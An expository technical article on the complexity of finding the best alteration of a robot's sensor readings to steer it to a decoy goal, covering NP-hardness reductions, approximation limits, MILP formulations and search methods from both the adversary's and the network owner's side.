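An algorithm is pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and the magnitude of the numbers in it. An NP-hard problem with such an algorithm is weakly NP-hard. A strongly NP-hard problem remains NP-hard even when all its numbers are at most polynomial in the input length, so it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P equals NP. Knapsack with whole-number weights and values is only weakly NP-hard.

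The table method dates from Richard Bellman's work in 1957. Merging the tables for two groups of items requires (min, +)-convolution, which combines two lists by finding the smallest sum of two entries whose positions add up to a given number. For lists of length m, the obvious method takes about m² steps, and many researchers had conjectured that no method could take fewer than m^(2−δ) steps for any fixed δ above 0. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this conjecture. Building on that work, *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Zhou, 2026) improves on the table method by solving knapsack exactly in about n + w^1.961 steps, where w is the largest single weight, however large the capacity. The same bound holds if w is instead the largest value.

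The restriction to whole numbers matters because a cost in the alteration problem can be any non-negative fraction. Wojtczak (2018) proved in *On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems* that knapsack with fractional weights and values is strongly NP-complete. The usual approach is to multiply all the fractions by a common denominator and then use the table. But in Wojtczak's instances the denominators contain many different primes, so the common denominator is enormous even though each numerator and denominator is small.

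The hard instances have 2k items, each with a weight close to 1 and a value equal to its weight. The weights add up to exactly 2k, and the question is whether some of the items together weigh exactly k. The reduction of Rahmani and colleagues turns this into a sensor network in which each false reading costs about 1 unit, the budget is k, and the question is whether some alteration reaches a misleading probability of 1/4. The numerators and denominators in this alteration problem are small too, so combining the two proofs, which neither paper does, shows that the problem is strongly NP-hard if costs can be arbitrary fractions.

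In practice, costs are more likely to be whole numbers or decimals with a few places, such as 2.5 units of energy. Wojtczak points out that finite decimals do not cause this difficulty, because multiplying them by a power of ten gives whole numbers of moderate length. For such costs, the knapsack reduction does not settle whether an algorithm can find the best alteration quickly whenever the costs are small.

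### When a nearly best alteration is enough

A defender who wants to trap an intruder might accept an alteration that is 1 per cent worse than the best. The knapsack problem can be approximated this closely with a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which, for any error ε > 0, returns a selection worth at least 1 − ε times the optimum in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε.

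A simple version discards items that are too heavy to fit on their own, then rounds every value down to a multiple of u = εv/n, where v is the largest remaining value. Each item loses less than u, so a selection of at most n items loses less than εv. The most valuable remaining item fits on its own, so the optimum is at least v and the loss is less than ε times the optimum. The rounded values are small whole multiples of u, so the program can now use a table that lists the smallest weight for each total value. This takes about n³/ε steps, or 12.5 million for 50 items and an error of 1 per cent.

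Ibarra and Kim published the first such scheme in 1975, with a running time that grew as (1/ε)⁴. Chen, Lian and colleagues reduced this to about (1/ε)^1.981 in *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2026).

In the reduction, the misleading probability is the total value divided by 2V, so an approximation has the same relative error in both. In the five-item example, an FPTAS with an error of 1 per cent would find an alteration with a misleading probability of at least 0.2475. An owner auditing the network could also use it to bound the risk, because the best alteration can succeed at most 1/0.99 times as often as the one it finds. Every instance that the reduction produces has such a scheme, so the reduction cannot show that good approximations are hard to find.

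A proof of strong NP-hardness would not settle this either. Wojtczak stresses that the theorem ruling out an FPTAS for strongly NP-hard problems, unless P equals NP, assumes an objective with whole-number values. Knapsack with fractions is strongly NP-complete but still has an FPTAS. The misleading probability is also a fraction, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

These fast methods for knapsack do not automatically work for sensor alteration in general, because they rely on each item having the same value whichever other items are in the knapsack. This holds in the constructed worlds because the agent passes through only one item state per run. But when the agent can return to an earlier state, as in the looping example above, the contribution of one false reading can depend on the others. A table that keeps only the best selection for each budget could then discard a false reading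 that contributes almost nothing by itself but much more once the adversary adds another.

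## Is the problem still hard when alterations cost nothing?

The problem is still hard, because the adversary must alter a reading the same way in every state that produces it. Suppose a robot without memory sees red at two junctions, and must turn left at one and right at the other to reach the decoy. Whatever the adversary reports in place of red, the robot makes the same turn at both. With many such readings, the adversary has to find a combination of reports that works in enough places at once, which is NP-hard even if every alteration is free.

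### Choosing an alteration is choosing a policy

A controller with only one node is a function γ from readings to actions. Under an alteration α, the agent takes the action γ(α(o)) whenever the true reading is o, so it behaves exactly like an agent with unaltered sensors and the memoryless policy π(o) = γ(α(o)).

By altering readings, the adversary can produce any memoryless policy, provided that the controller chooses each action at one or more readings. To make the agent take action a when the true reading is o, the adversary reports a reading that leads to a. We can ensure that such readings exist by adding to Ω, for each action, a spare reading that no state produces. The highest misleading probability is then the highest probability of reaching the decoy goal under any deterministic memoryless policy, which is one that always takes the same action at the same reading. Rahmani and colleagues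 do not make this connection, but it lets us apply decades of results on memoryless policies to their problem.

Without spare readings, the adversary has fewer options. The controller in Rahmani and colleagues' grid experiments commands only moves north or east, so altering its sensor readings cannot make the robot go south.

If the controller has memory, each reading determines an action and a next node for every current node. There are (|A||N|)^|N| such mappings, or 64 for four actions and two nodes. If each mapping has its own spare reading, choosing a free alteration amounts to designing the best controller with |N| nodes. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with k memory states is a memoryless policy in a larger world, whose states pair a world state with a memory state. The design problem therefore stays in NP for small controllers.

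When alterations are free, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the controller has one node and every state has its own reading. The adversary can then choose the action at each state separately, as if planning for an agent that sees the true state, and find the best choices with a linear program. The worlds built from knapsacks therefore become easy once alterations are free. This method fails for controllers with memory, because the agent may visit the same state in different nodes, and the adversary must use the same report for all of them.

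### What was already known about memoryless policies

Deciding whether any memoryless policy earns a positive reward is NP-complete. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credit the proof to Littman (1994) and a later paper by Mundhenk and others. The result also covers decoy goals, because the reward can be 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise.

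*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is also NP-complete to decide whether policies that have a fixed amount of memory and may choose actions at random can bring the probability of reaching a target as close to 1 as desired. Without a limit on memory, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

An example from their paper, restated here in terms of sensor alteration, shows that random choices can make a large difference. A robot starts in the first of two grey cells. If it waits there, it drifts into the second cell with probability 1/2 (a number chosen here for illustration) and otherwise stays where it is. Waiting in the second cell has no effect. Turning sends the robot into a pit from the first cell and to the decoy from the second. Under any fixed alteration, the robot either always waits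 or always turns, so it never reaches the decoy. An adversary who could make it turn at random in 1 per cent of its moves would succeed with probability 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98.

Allowing random reports also makes the problem harder to classify. Asadi and colleagues note that deciding whether a randomised memoryless policy can reach a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. They call whether that problem is in NP a major open question. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) concludes that even for random controllers that ignore their readings, placing the problem in NP would settle long-standing open questions in computer science. The sensor-alteration problem avoids this complication because α is a fixed map, which a checker can evaluate exactly.

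### A reduction from 3-SAT

These results imply that the problem is still hard when alterations cost nothing, but a direct proof is short and gives more information. Asadi and colleagues use almost the same construction for policies. Applying it to sensor alteration is new, as neither they nor Rahmani and colleagues do this.

An instance of 3-SAT has n true-or-false variables, x₁ to xₙ, and m clauses. Each clause consists of three literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. We can assume that the three variables in a clause are different. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, that is, makes at least one literal in each clause true.

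The constructed world has a start state, a decoy state, a safe state and one state for each of the 3m literals. The agent has two actions, "true" and "false", and the world works as follows:

- From the start state, either action leads to the first literal of a clause, which the world draws at random with probability 1/m each.
- At a literal, the reading is the name of the variable, such as x₄, whether or not the literal is negated.
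- If the agent's action makes the literal true, the world moves to the decoy. Otherwise, it moves to the next literal of the same clause or, after the third, to the safe state.
- The agent stays in the decoy or the safe state once it arrives.

The start state has its own reading, and the decoy and the safe state share another. There are also two spare readings, T and F. The one-node controller chooses "true" when it reads T and "false" at any other reading. Every alteration costs 0, and the budget is 0. The world has 3m + 3 states and n + 4 readings, so a computer can construct it quickly.

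Each alteration corresponds to an assignment. If the adversary reports x₄ as T, the agent plays "true" at every state where x₄ occurs. With any other report, it plays "false" at all of them. The adversary cannot make x₄ true in one clause and false in another because the reading is the same. Once the world has drawn a clause, the agent reaches the decoy exactly when the assignment satisfies that clause, so

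Pr(α) = (number of clauses satisfied)/m.

Both actions have the same effect at the start, the decoy and the safe state, so changing the other readings makes no difference. The result therefore also holds if the adversary is not allowed to alter the reading at s₀.

Take the two clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄". The world has nine states and eight readings. Four of the possible alterations give these results:

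| Readings reported as T | If the world draws the first clause | If it draws the second clause | Misleading probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe after three literals | Decoy at "not x₁" | 1/2 |
| x₁ | Decoy at x₁ | Decoy at "not x₂" | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Decoy at x₁ | Safe after three literals | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₄ | Decoy at x₁ | Decoy at x₄ | 1 |

Reporting x₁ as T is enough to make success certain. Reporting x₂ as T as well costs nothing but halves the probability of success, because the agent fails to make "not x₂" true in the second clause. Altering x₄ too makes success certain again.

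Some alteration misleads the agent with probability 1 if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm for the problem with free alterations would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. An alteration is still a short certificate, so the yes-or-no version of this problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

The problem is also strongly NP-hard, because this reduction uses no large numbers. All costs and the budget are 0, the threshold is 1, and the only fractions are the probabilities 1/m. The knapsack reduction leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could find the best alteration whenever the costs are small whole numbers. This reduction shows that none can unless P equals NP. The earlier running-time estimate, which assumes the conjecture by Stearns and Hunt, also no longer needs costs with many digits, because the number of readings here grows at most linearly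 with the length of the formula.

### No guaranteed fraction of the optimum

Knapsack has fast algorithms that come within 1 per cent of the optimum, but the worlds built from 3-SAT have none unless P equals NP. The proof uses a theorem from Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) about formulas with exactly three literals in each clause. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses.

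Suppose a fast algorithm always found an alteration with at least 0.9 times the highest misleading probability. If a formula is satisfiable, the highest probability is 1, so the algorithm's alteration would reach at least 0.9. If no assignment satisfies more than 0.88 of the clauses, no alteration could exceed 0.88. We could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula by computing the misleading probability of the algorithm's alteration, but distinguishing them is NP-hard by Håstad's theorem. The same argument excludes every guaranteed factor above 7/8.

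In these particular worlds, a factor of 7/8 is easy to achieve. If the adversary tosses a coin for each variable to choose between reporting T and F, each literal is false with probability 1/2, and all three literals of a clause are false with probability 1/8. The misleading probability is therefore 7/8 on average. A program can guarantee at least 7/8 by fixing the reports one at a time, each time choosing T or F according to which leaves the higher average.

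Other worlds exclude smaller factors. Suppose the agent has to satisfy k clauses in a row, which the world draws independently. We make k copies of the clause states, with a state before each copy where the world draws a clause. A satisfied literal in one copy leads to the next draw, and in the last copy it leads to the decoy. A failed clause in any copy leads to the safe state. All copies use the same readings for the variables, so the adversary is still choosing a single assignment. If it satisfies a share p of the clauses, the agent passes each copy with probability p, and

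Pr(α) = p^k.

With k draws, the highest misleading probability is still 1 for a satisfiable formula. If no assignment satisfies more than 0.88 of the clauses, that probability is at most 0.88^k, which is about 0.46 for k = 6 and 0.009 for k = 37. Six draws are therefore enough to rule out a guaranteed approximation factor of 1/2, and 37 are enough to rule out 1/100. Any constant factor above 0 can be ruled out with some fixed k, which makes the world only about k times as large. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a constant approximation factor for sensor alteration, even when alterations are free.

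With m² draws, the proof would not need Håstad's theorem. If a formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least one of the m clauses, so the probability of misleading the agent is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), and so at most e^(−m). Lusena and colleagues use this technique for agents that receive no useful readings and choose each action by the time alone.

Their sketch of the older NP-completeness proof leads to an even stronger result. In that construction, the world is deterministic. The agent passes through all m clauses in a fixed order and reaches the target only if it satisfies every one. When the construction is translated to sensor alteration, the probability of misleading the agent is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Even deciding whether the adversary has any chance of success is therefore NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed a millionth of the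 optimal probability would have to find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

Lusena and colleagues also show that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one. In the world with a fixed order of clauses, only a satisfying assignment scores above 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the average over all assignments is also above 0, so any assignment that scores at least the average must satisfy the formula.

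The random draws are still useful because they keep the runs short. A single draw gives at most four moves, and 37 draws give at most 148, however many clauses the formula has, whereas visiting all m clauses in order can take about 3m moves. Very short runs allow some guarantee. If an agent with one node always reaches the decoy within t moves or not at all, a successful route involves at most t different readings. An adversary who can induce any action and picks one at random for each reading will match the best policy along that route with probability at least 1/|A|^t. The average misleading probability is therefore at least that fraction of the optimum, which is 1/1,024 for two actions and ten moves.

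The fixed-order construction limits what the owner of a sensor network can learn from a fast audit. Suppose a program always gives a valid upper bound on the probability that the agent is misled, and the bound is below 1 whenever no alteration can succeed. Running it on the fixed-order world would show whether the formula is satisfiable. So unless P equals NP, any fast program whose bounds are always valid must return 1 for some networks that no alteration can compromise.

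### Why hardness does not protect a particular system

These proofs concern only the worst case, so a fast algorithm may still work on a given base or robot. Lusena and colleagues likewise note that existing algorithms for finding policies are fast and close to optimal on many instances, though nobody can guarantee this for all of them. In *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*, Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues (2020) computed deterministic memoryless policies with a mixed-integer linear program and report that their method works on a broad range of benchmarks. An adversary with free alterations and a one-node target could use the same program.

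The difficulty depends more on the number of readings than on the size of the world. With seven readings, a computer can try every alteration, and the work grows only polynomially with the number of cells in the grid. If the controller has one node and two actions, these alterations produce at most 128 different behaviours. Hard instances need many readings, each shared by states where different actions are best, so that the adversary has to trade one state off against another.

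An owner can also get a useful bound by ignoring the conflicts. Winterer and colleagues use the best result for an agent that sees the true state as an upper limit on what any policy can achieve with readings alone. For decoy goals, a linear program can compute the corresponding limit in polynomial time, and the limit holds for every alteration and every controller. If it is 0.05, no saboteur can have more than a 5 per cent chance of success by altering readings. In the 3-SAT worlds the limit is always 1, which is no help to the owner, because an agent that saw the true state could satisfy each clause separately.

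The best fixed alteration may be hard to find and still fail. Kaelbling (1996) warns that even the best mapping from readings to actions can perform very poorly. This happens in the corridor with two grey cells, where every fixed alteration fails. But such mappings, called memoryless policies, often do well in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites an earlier method, also based on mixed-integer programming, whose policies came within 20 per cent of the best possible value on 60 per cent of the problems in a large benchmark. That benchmark measures rewards, not the probability of reaching a decoy, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how much an adversary loses by having to commit to a fixed alteration.

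## How is the best alteration computed?

The best alteration is the solution to a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that simultaneously chooses the false readings and computes the probability that they mislead the agent. Rahmani and colleagues give such a program and solve it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The printed version lacks two conditions, so it can return wrong answers, but both are easy to add.

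### The variables and constraints

The program has a variable x(o, o′) for every pair of readings. It is 1 if the sensors report o′ when the true reading is o, and 0 otherwise. With unaltered sensors, x(o, o) = 1 for every o.

The other variables, z(s, n, o), range from 0 to 1. If the sensors report o in state s, z(s, n, o) is the probability of reaching the decoy from state s and node n. Otherwise, it is 0. Adding z(s, n, o) over all reports o gives the probability of reaching the decoy from s and n, because only one term can be positive.

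The program maximises z(s₀, n₀, O(s₀)) under these constraints:

- The sum of c(o, o′) x(o, o′) over all pairs of readings is at most B.
- x(O(s₀), O(s₀)) = 1, so the adversary cannot alter the reading at the start.
- In a decoy state, z(s, n, o) = x(O(s), o).
- In any other state, z(s, n, o) = x(O(s), o) × Σ P(s, a, s′) z(s′, n′, o′), where a = γ(n, o), n′ = δ(n, o), and the sum runs over all s′ and o′.

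The last constraint is the equation for the product chain, multiplied by x so that it applies only to the report the adversary has chosen. The constraint on the start affects every state with the same reading as s₀. For example, if the robot starts in a cell without a beacon, the adversary cannot make any cell without a beacon look like it has one.

In the earlier example with u and v, action E at u leads to the decoy with probability 0.1 and N with probability 0.9, while E at v leads back to s₀. The controller plays E on o₀ and o₁, and N on o₂. It has one node, so we can leave out n and write x₁₂ for x(o₁, o₂) and z_u2 for z(u, o₂). We can also ignore reports of o₀, which have the same effect as o₁, and assume that the adversary cannot alter the readings at the goal and the decoy. The constraints are then

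z_u1 = x₁₁ (0.1 + 0.9 z_goal)

z_u2 = x₁₂ (0.9 + 0.1 z_goal)

z_v1 = x₂₁ z_start

z_v2 = x₂₂ z_goal

z_start = 0.8 (z_u1 + z_u2) + 0.2 (z_v1 + z_v2).

If each change costs 1, the budget constraint is x₁₂ + x₂₁ ≤ B. With a budget of 2, the program can swap the two readings by setting x₁₂ and x₂₁ to 1 and x₁₁ and x₂₂ to 0. If z_goal is 0, this gives z_start = 0.72 + 0.2 z_start, so z_start is 0.9, as before.

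### Replacing the products

These constraints are not yet linear, because terms such as x₂₁ z_start multiply two unknowns. Rahmani and colleagues replace each product of an x and a z with a new variable ℓ and add four inequalities:

ℓ ≥ 0, ℓ ≤ z, ℓ ≤ x, and ℓ ≥ z − (1 − x).

If x = 0, the first and third inequalities force ℓ to be 0, and the fourth only requires ℓ ≥ z − 1, which is always true. If x = 1, the second and fourth force ℓ to equal z. In both cases ℓ equals the product.

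The technique is standard. Cohen and Parmentier (2022) use it in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* to compute memoryless policies, and call the inequalities McCormick inequalities after a 1976 paper. The inequalities are exact only when x is 0 or 1. If x = 0.5 and z = 0.6, ℓ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, although the product is 0.3. This doesn't affect the final answer, because x must be a whole number there, but the solver tries fractional values along the way, and the slack weakens its upper bounds.

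### The two missing conditions

Each true reading must have exactly one report, so the program needs the condition

Σ x(o, o′) = 1 for every o, where the sum runs over all o′.

The printed program omits it. In the example with a budget of 1, the solver could therefore set both x₁₁ and x₁₂ to 1, as if the robot at u received both readings and took both actions. The probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 would sum to 1, and the program would return 0.8, although the best alteration achieves 0.72. With a budget of 2, it would return 1 instead of 0.9.

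The program must also set z to 0 in trapped states, because the equations alone don't determine z there and maximising will set it to 1. In the world built from five knapsack items, every run ends in the safe state or the decoy, so if z is 1 in both, it is also 1 at the start. The program as printed would therefore return 1 for every budget, even 0, but the correct answer for a budget of 7 is 0.25.

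Rahmani and colleagues report that their code found the best alteration in this world. Every alteration would score the same in the printed program, so the code probably handled the safe state. The number of constraints they report suggests that the code included both conditions. The knapsack world has nine states, nine readings and three nodes. A product variable for every combination of two states, two nodes and two readings makes 59,049 products, with four inequalities each. Adding the budget constraint, the start constraint and one equation for each of the 243 z variables gives 236,441 constraints. Rahmani and colleagues report 236,477, which is 36 more. Nine sum conditions, one per reading, and 27 equations that set z to 0 in the safe state, one for each node and report, would account for the difference. The paper does not list these constraints, so the match is only circumstantial evidence.

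A program without the two conditions never returns too low a value, because every real alteration, with its true probabilities, still satisfies the remaining constraints. The owner of a sensor network therefore gets a valid upper bound, though it may be too high to be useful. An adversary could be worse off, because in the knapsack world the solver could return no alterations, since doing nothing already appears certain to succeed. Users can detect the error by computing the chosen alteration's misleading probability from its product chain and comparing it with the solver's value.

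### Traps that an alteration creates

Some states cannot reach the decoy under any alteration, and a program can find them before starting the solver. It draws the arrows for every possible report at once, searches backwards from the decoy, and sets z to 0 in every pair the search does not mark. This check is enough for the knapsack world.

The advance search is not enough when an alteration creates a new trap. In the earlier example of two neighbouring cells, the robot goes to the decoy if the sensor readings are left unaltered, but moves back and forth forever if the adversary reports blue as green. The search marks both cells because one possible report leads to the decoy. Under the false report, the equations require only that the two cells have the same z, so the solver can set z to 1 even though the robot never reaches the decoy.

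Winterer and colleagues found the same flaw when computing memoryless policies and fixed it with reachability constraints. They assign a rank between 0 and 1 to each state that some policy could trap. A state can have a positive probability of reaching the target only if one of its successors has a higher rank. In the two-cell loop, each cell would need a higher rank than the other, which is impossible, so both probabilities must be 0.

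Adapted to sensor alteration, which Winterer and colleagues do not discuss, the constraints use a rank r_q for each pair q = (s, n) and a variable t(q, q′), equal to 0 or 1, for each possible step from q to q′. If there are m pairs, the constraints for every q outside the decoy are

r_q + 1/m ≤ r_q′ + 1 − t(q, q′), and

z(s, n, o) ≤ Σ t(q, q′), where the sum runs over the successors of q under report o.

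The first allows t(q, q′) to be 1 only if q′ has a higher rank than q. The second forces z to be 0 if no such step is available.

These constraints rule out every false solution. Suppose some pairs had values above their true probabilities, and consider the group with the largest excess. Each pair's excess is the average of its successors' excesses, so the successors of every pair in the group are also in the group. All pairs in the group have positive values, and none is in the decoy, where the value is always correct. Each would therefore need a higher-ranked successor within the group, which is impossible because the group is finite. The true probabilities still satisfy the constraints, because pairs can be ranked higher the fewer steps they are from the decoy.

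Dräger, Forejt and colleagues had already used this repair in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), where they excluded false solutions with a ranking and proved their program correct. They were solving a different problem, finding controllers that leave as many actions open as possible while still guaranteeing a required result.

The t variables can make the program much harder to solve, so it is worth checking whether they are needed. The grid experiments of Rahmani and colleagues don't need them, because the controller commands only moves north or east and the robot sometimes slips sideways. Whatever the sensors report, the robot can always move north or east with some probability. It therefore has a route to the goal or the decoy from every cell, and setting z to 0 at the goal is enough.

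Another way to avoid the t variables is to assume that the robot breaks down with a small probability before each move. Winterer and colleagues note that when later rewards count for less, their program needs no reachability constraints and is considerably smaller. A breakdown probability of 1 per cent has the same effect here, because it multiplies the right-hand side of each equation outside the decoy by 0.99. In a loop of two cells, the equations become z₁ = 0.99 z₂ and z₂ = 0.99 z₁, and the only solution is z₁ = z₂ = 0. In the example with u and v, the swap now gives 0.878 instead of 0.9. The lower figure may be more realistic for a robot with a limited battery, but an owner cannot use it as an upper bound on the probability that the robot ever reaches the decoy.

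### How large the program is

The program has |Ω|² variables x, |S||N||Ω| variables z, and many more products. A product x(O(s), o) z(s′, n′, o′) depends on two states, one node and two readings, so there are up to |S|²|N||Ω|² of them. The knapsack program had |N| times as many, apparently because it had a separate copy of each product for every current node n, even though n does not appear in the product.

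The largest grid that Rahmani and colleagues tested has 45 × 45 cells, eight readings and a controller with three nodes. With 2,025 states, there would be about 787 million products. But the robot can move only to a neighbouring cell, so most pairs of states never occur in succession. Rahmani and colleagues create a product only if some action can lead from s to s′. If E is the number of such pairs of states, the total number of variables is

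|Ω|² + |S||N||Ω| + E|N||Ω|².

On the largest grid, E is about 8,100, assuming that a robot told to move into a wall may stay where it is. The formula then gives about 1.6 million variables, consistent with the reported "more than 1.6 million." E grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas the number of all pairs of states grows with the square of that number.

The program could be smaller still, because the maximisation makes the products unnecessary. Winterer and colleagues use an inequality for each state and action in place of an equation with products. For sensor alteration, let y(s, n) be the probability of reaching the decoy from the pair (s, n), and require for every report o that

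y(s, n) ≤ 1 − x(O(s), o) + Σ P(s, a, s′) y(s′, n′),

with a and n′ determined by n and o as before. If the adversary does not choose report o, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the inequality has no effect. If the adversary does, y(s, n) can be at most the correct average, and the solver raises it as far as it can. The two missing conditions are needed here too. With no report chosen for a reading, y could be 1 wherever that reading occurs.

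On the largest grid, this version has 6,075 probabilities, 64 variables x and about 48,600 inequalities. Rahmani and colleagues did not try it. A smaller program is not always faster, because its bounds can be weaker. Suppose none of eight free reports at a junction can lead the robot to the decoy. If the solver sets each x to 1/8, the inequalities allow y to be 7/8 at that junction, whereas the version with products gives 0. Combining all reports that prompt the same action and next node into one inequality tightens the bound, but if the eight reports prompt two different actions, y can still be 1/2.

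### Branch and bound

MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number condition and solves the resulting linear program, called the relaxation. Every valid alteration is also a feasible solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum is an upper bound on the misleading probability. If some x is fractional in that optimum, the solver creates two subproblems, one with that x set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats the process for each. It discards any subproblem whose bound is no higher than the best alteration found so far.

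In the knapsack example with a budget of 7, the relaxation can alter part of a reading for part of its cost. The search could proceed as follows:

| Subproblem | Relaxed optimum | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.25625 | Alters o₁, o₂, o₃ and a quarter of o₄, so it splits on o₄ |
| o₄ altered | 0.25 | Finds a real alteration: o₁, o₂ and o₄ |
| o₄ unaltered | 0.255 | Alters o₁, o₂, o₃ and a fifth of o₅, so it splits on o₅ |
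| o₄ unaltered, o₅ altered | 0.2375 | Discards it, since 0.2375 is below 0.25 |
| o₄ and o₅ unaltered | 0.225 | Discards it, since 0.225 is below 0.25 |

The solver proves that 0.25 is optimal after solving five linear programs. These bounds assume that the program sets x to 0 for every forbidden change. The hardness proof also works if each forbidden change costs B + 1, which is 8 here, but the relaxation could then make seven eighths of a forbidden change within the budget. Reporting o♣ as an item reading to that extent would give a value of 0.4375, so the search would start from a much weaker bound.

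The solver can stop early and still give a useful answer. After the first three rows, it has found an alteration that succeeds with probability 0.25, and the highest bound among the remaining subproblems is 0.255, so no saboteur with this budget can succeed more than 25.5 per cent of the time. An owner who would accept a saboteur success rate of 30 per cent could stop the solver after the first row, before it has found any alteration.

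The optimality gap that solvers report is the relative difference between the best solution and the best bound. Here it is about 2 per cent. Cohen and Parmentier ran Gurobi for up to an hour on each of 28 benchmark problems in which an agent without memory maximises its reward over a limited number of steps. Gurobi proved its best policy optimal in 24 of them and left a gap of at most 0.7 per cent in the other four. The number of states predicted solving time poorly. A problem with 11 states took 8 seconds, while one with two states took 945 seconds.

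Finding a good solution is often much faster than proving that there is no better one. Winterer and colleagues report that Gurobi often found a first policy quickly, and that it was often close to the best, but the solver then spent a long time improving it or proving it optimal. Dräger and colleagues also recommend stopping early when time is short. An adversary can do so because it needs only a good alteration, but an owner who wants to show that a network is safe may have to wait for the solver to lower its upper bound on what any alteration could achieve.

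The bound can fall slowly because the relaxation mixes alterations that cannot apply together. For example, the earlier robot must turn left at one red junction and then right at another to reach the decoy, and no fixed alteration can make it do both. In the relaxation, red can be reported half as "left" and half as "right". At the second junction z is then 1/2, and at the first the inequalities for ℓ allow 1/2 again, although multiplying would give 1/4. The bound is therefore 0.5 when the true value is 0. Splitting on the report for red corrects the bound immediately, but a world with many such readings may require many splits.

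*Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) explains that the McCormick inequalities are only as strong as the known upper limits on the probabilities in them. If the only known limit is 1, the inequalities do not enforce that an agent's action depends on its reading and not directly on the state. Cohen and Parmentier prove that the relaxation of their own program gives the same value as an agent that sees the state. They add inequalities that tighten the bound but make the program larger and each relaxation slower to solve. The program of Rahmani and colleagues has no comparable inequalities, and they suggest looking for a formulation with fewer variables and constraints.

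### Enumeration, greedy choice and local search

With few readings, trying every affordable alteration is a serious alternative to the MILP. The grid experiments have eight readings, one of which is fixed because it occurs at the start. The adversary can change each of the other seven to any of seven alternatives. If every change costs 1 and the budget is 4, the number of alterations is

1 + 7 × 7 + 21 × 7² + 35 × 7³ + 35 × 7⁴ = 97,119.

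Each requires the solution of one system of linear equations.

Most of these alterations are also equivalent to others. According to Rahmani and colleagues' description, the controller distinguishes only three kinds of reading: those that send it east, those that send it north, and the blank reading, at which it keeps its heading. Replacing one eastward reading with another changes nothing. For each true reading, the adversary therefore needs to consider only the cheapest report of each kind. With at most four changes, that leaves

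1 + 7 × 2 + 21 × 2² + 35 × 2³ + 35 × 2⁴ = 939

alterations, which a computer can easily evaluate even on the largest grid. Rahmani and colleagues do not make this reduction. It would help the MILP as well, which would need only 24 variables x instead of 64. Enumeration also gives the owner a proven maximum, because it leaves no alteration untested. It becomes impractical when there are many readings and the controller responds to them in many different ways.

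A greedy method starts with truthful sensors and repeatedly makes the change that fits the remaining budget and most increases the probability of misleading the agent per unit of cost. It needs few evaluations, but in the knapsack example it reaches a probability of only 0.225 instead of 0.25. It can also fail completely. Suppose the robot reaches the decoy only if it takes a wrong turn at two successive junctions, each with its own reading. Neither false reading alone raises the probability of reaching the decoy, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing either, even if the budget covers both and together they would succeed with certainty.

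Local search improves an existing alteration by small changes. Starting from the greedy result in the knapsack example, it can reach the best alteration by restoring o₃ and altering o₄ instead. It must make both changes in one step, because restoring o₃ first lowers the probability and altering o₄ first exceeds the budget. Allowing two changes at a time would also solve the example with two junctions, but for any such limit there are worlds where the search fails. In the deterministic world built from a 3-SAT formula, every alteration scores 0 unless it satisfies all the clauses, so the search cannot tell which changes are progress. Neither greedy choice nor local search provides an upper bound, so a low result does not show that the network is safe.

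### Methods from controller synthesis

*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to search for good controllers without a MILP. The method treats a set of possible controllers as a family of Markov chains and discards large parts of the family at once. The possible alterations of a fixed controller's readings also form such a family, so the method can be adapted to find the best alteration, although the paper does not do this.

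The bound for a family of alterations is the solution value of an easier problem, in which the adversary sees the state and the controller's node and can choose a new report at every step. An algorithm can solve this problem quickly, and no fixed alteration in the family can do better than its solution. If the bound is below the best result so far, the algorithm discards the whole family. *Search and Explore* (2023) describes the same idea for controllers, where the solution to the easier problem follows some member of the family at each step but may switch to another at the next.

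Otherwise, the algorithm checks whether the solution uses the same report wherever the same true reading occurs, in every state and node. If so, the solution is a fixed alteration and the best in its family. If not, the algorithm picks a reading with conflicting reports and splits the family according to how the sensors report that reading. For the robot with two red junctions, the first bound is 1, because the adversary can report "left" at one and "right" at the other. After the split, every family has a bound of 0. The easier problem ignores the budget, so the algorithm must also discard families in which every alteration exceeds the budget, and split further when a consistent solution exceeds it.

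The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues can also use one failed alteration to rule out others. Suppose we want an alteration that succeeds with probability at least 0.5 in the example with u and v. With truthful sensors, the robot at u reaches the decoy with probability 0.1. From v, no alteration can achieve more than 0.9. As long as the robot plays E at u, the total probability of success is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. This is below 0.5, so every alteration that makes the robot play E at u can be ruled out, whatever the sensors report at v.

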